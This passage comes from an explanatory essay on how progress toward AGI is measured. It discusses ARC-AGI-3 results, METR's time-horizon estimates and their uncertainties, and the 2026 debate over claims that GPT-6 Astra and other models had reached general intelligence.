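The same list is good evidence that ARC-AGI-3 tested something new. GPT-5.6, from July, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 scored only 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, but even its lower score on ARC-AGI-3 was 55 points higher. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles in the first two tests had fully measured the ability to learn unfamiliar things, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek should have done better at the unfamiliar games in the third. ARC Prize therefore had a better reason to introduce a harder test than wanting to deny machines credit.

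ARC Prize also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a narrow sample of those skills. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. A new manager may have to work out what the goal should be while colleagues disagree about it. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Chollet had said that a rapid rise in scores would be such progress.

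The low scores at the start of each version are much less informative than they look. The designers choose tasks that people can do and current machines can't, so a new version will start near zero however close machines are to AGI. A score below 1% in March 2026 mostly showed that the designers had found a gap, not that the gap was enormous. Vahdati and colleagues made a related mistake when they took the large drop in scores from each version to the next as a sign of fundamental limits. The best models passed those supposed limits within months.

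In 2024 Chollet suggested a more demanding standard than any one version of the test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single score can establish this, because a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas, but it is a sensible way to use a series of tests. As of late 2026, ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement, neither of which fits well with a standard based on tasks that ordinary people find easy.

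### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's measure has no pass mark. It gives each model a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In one task, which takes a programmer about eight hours, the model must make a program for testing financial trades run faster without changing what it does.

The calculation uses a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If a model has even odds of finishing a two-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the length doubles, it will finish 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real results are less smooth. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

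The first five horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a report on METR's November results.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
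| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which he recalled as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can spend a month on it.

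The rate of improvement is more certain than the individual time horizons. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, a possibility that has not been tested.

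Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so progress since then looks more impressive by comparison.

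In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. But the models did badly when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI tests for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

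A horizon of a week doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. The people METR times are also new to each project, so they work more slowly than an experienced employee would.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favor for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but that would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. The messiness of real work, which METR has found makes models less successful, presumably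 explains some of the remaining difference.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They counted success in Turing's test as evidence and argued that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or good at everything, since no person is.

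Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that Chen and colleagues had confused high scores with general intelligence and had weakened the meaning of AGI. They made three main arguments, which are not equally good:

- **The original meaning of AGI was robust, flexible ability in new situations.** This is a fair description of what many early researchers wanted. But they say that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years, when AGI researchers had never agreed on a definition.
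- **The economic effects are too small.** They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and two of their other sources date from 2023, before most of the abilities in dispute existed. Hong's test of current models on real work is better evidence for the same point.
- **Similar behavior can come from different processes.** Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, without understanding much about people. Language models likewise often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable, but they were confident in doubtful cases where the people held back.

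The last argument is the most interesting, but it fits badly with the first. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only how much reward an agent earns across many environments. An agent that earned the same reward by a strange process would score just as well. People know that the pigeons don't understand much because pigeons fail at other tasks, and the language models' overconfidence also showed in their behavior. These examples are good reasons to test a wider range of behavior, but they give little reason to stop relying on behavior as evidence.

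The dispute intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". Both men's companies profit from enthusiasm about AI. Huang's opinion can't have depended on Astra, because Semafor had reported in March that he thought AGI was already here. At that time, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

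The AGI Society, which is associated with the AGI conferences, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test. It compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Several of the proposed tests had never been run on Astra, and the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's test.

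The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the discovery means judging all of the company's models as if they were one system.

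Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality:

- Follow a new film, and explain its plot and characters.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
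- Write biographies without inventing facts.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.
- Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

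The list is much better than a single test because a program built for one of these tasks would be useless at most of the others. Astra has made progress on some of the tasks, including checking proofs and learning new games, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are far simpler than commercial ones. But only seven of the tasks can be done without prize-winning work, so a system that does eight must produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of that quality, a requirement almost every human would fail.
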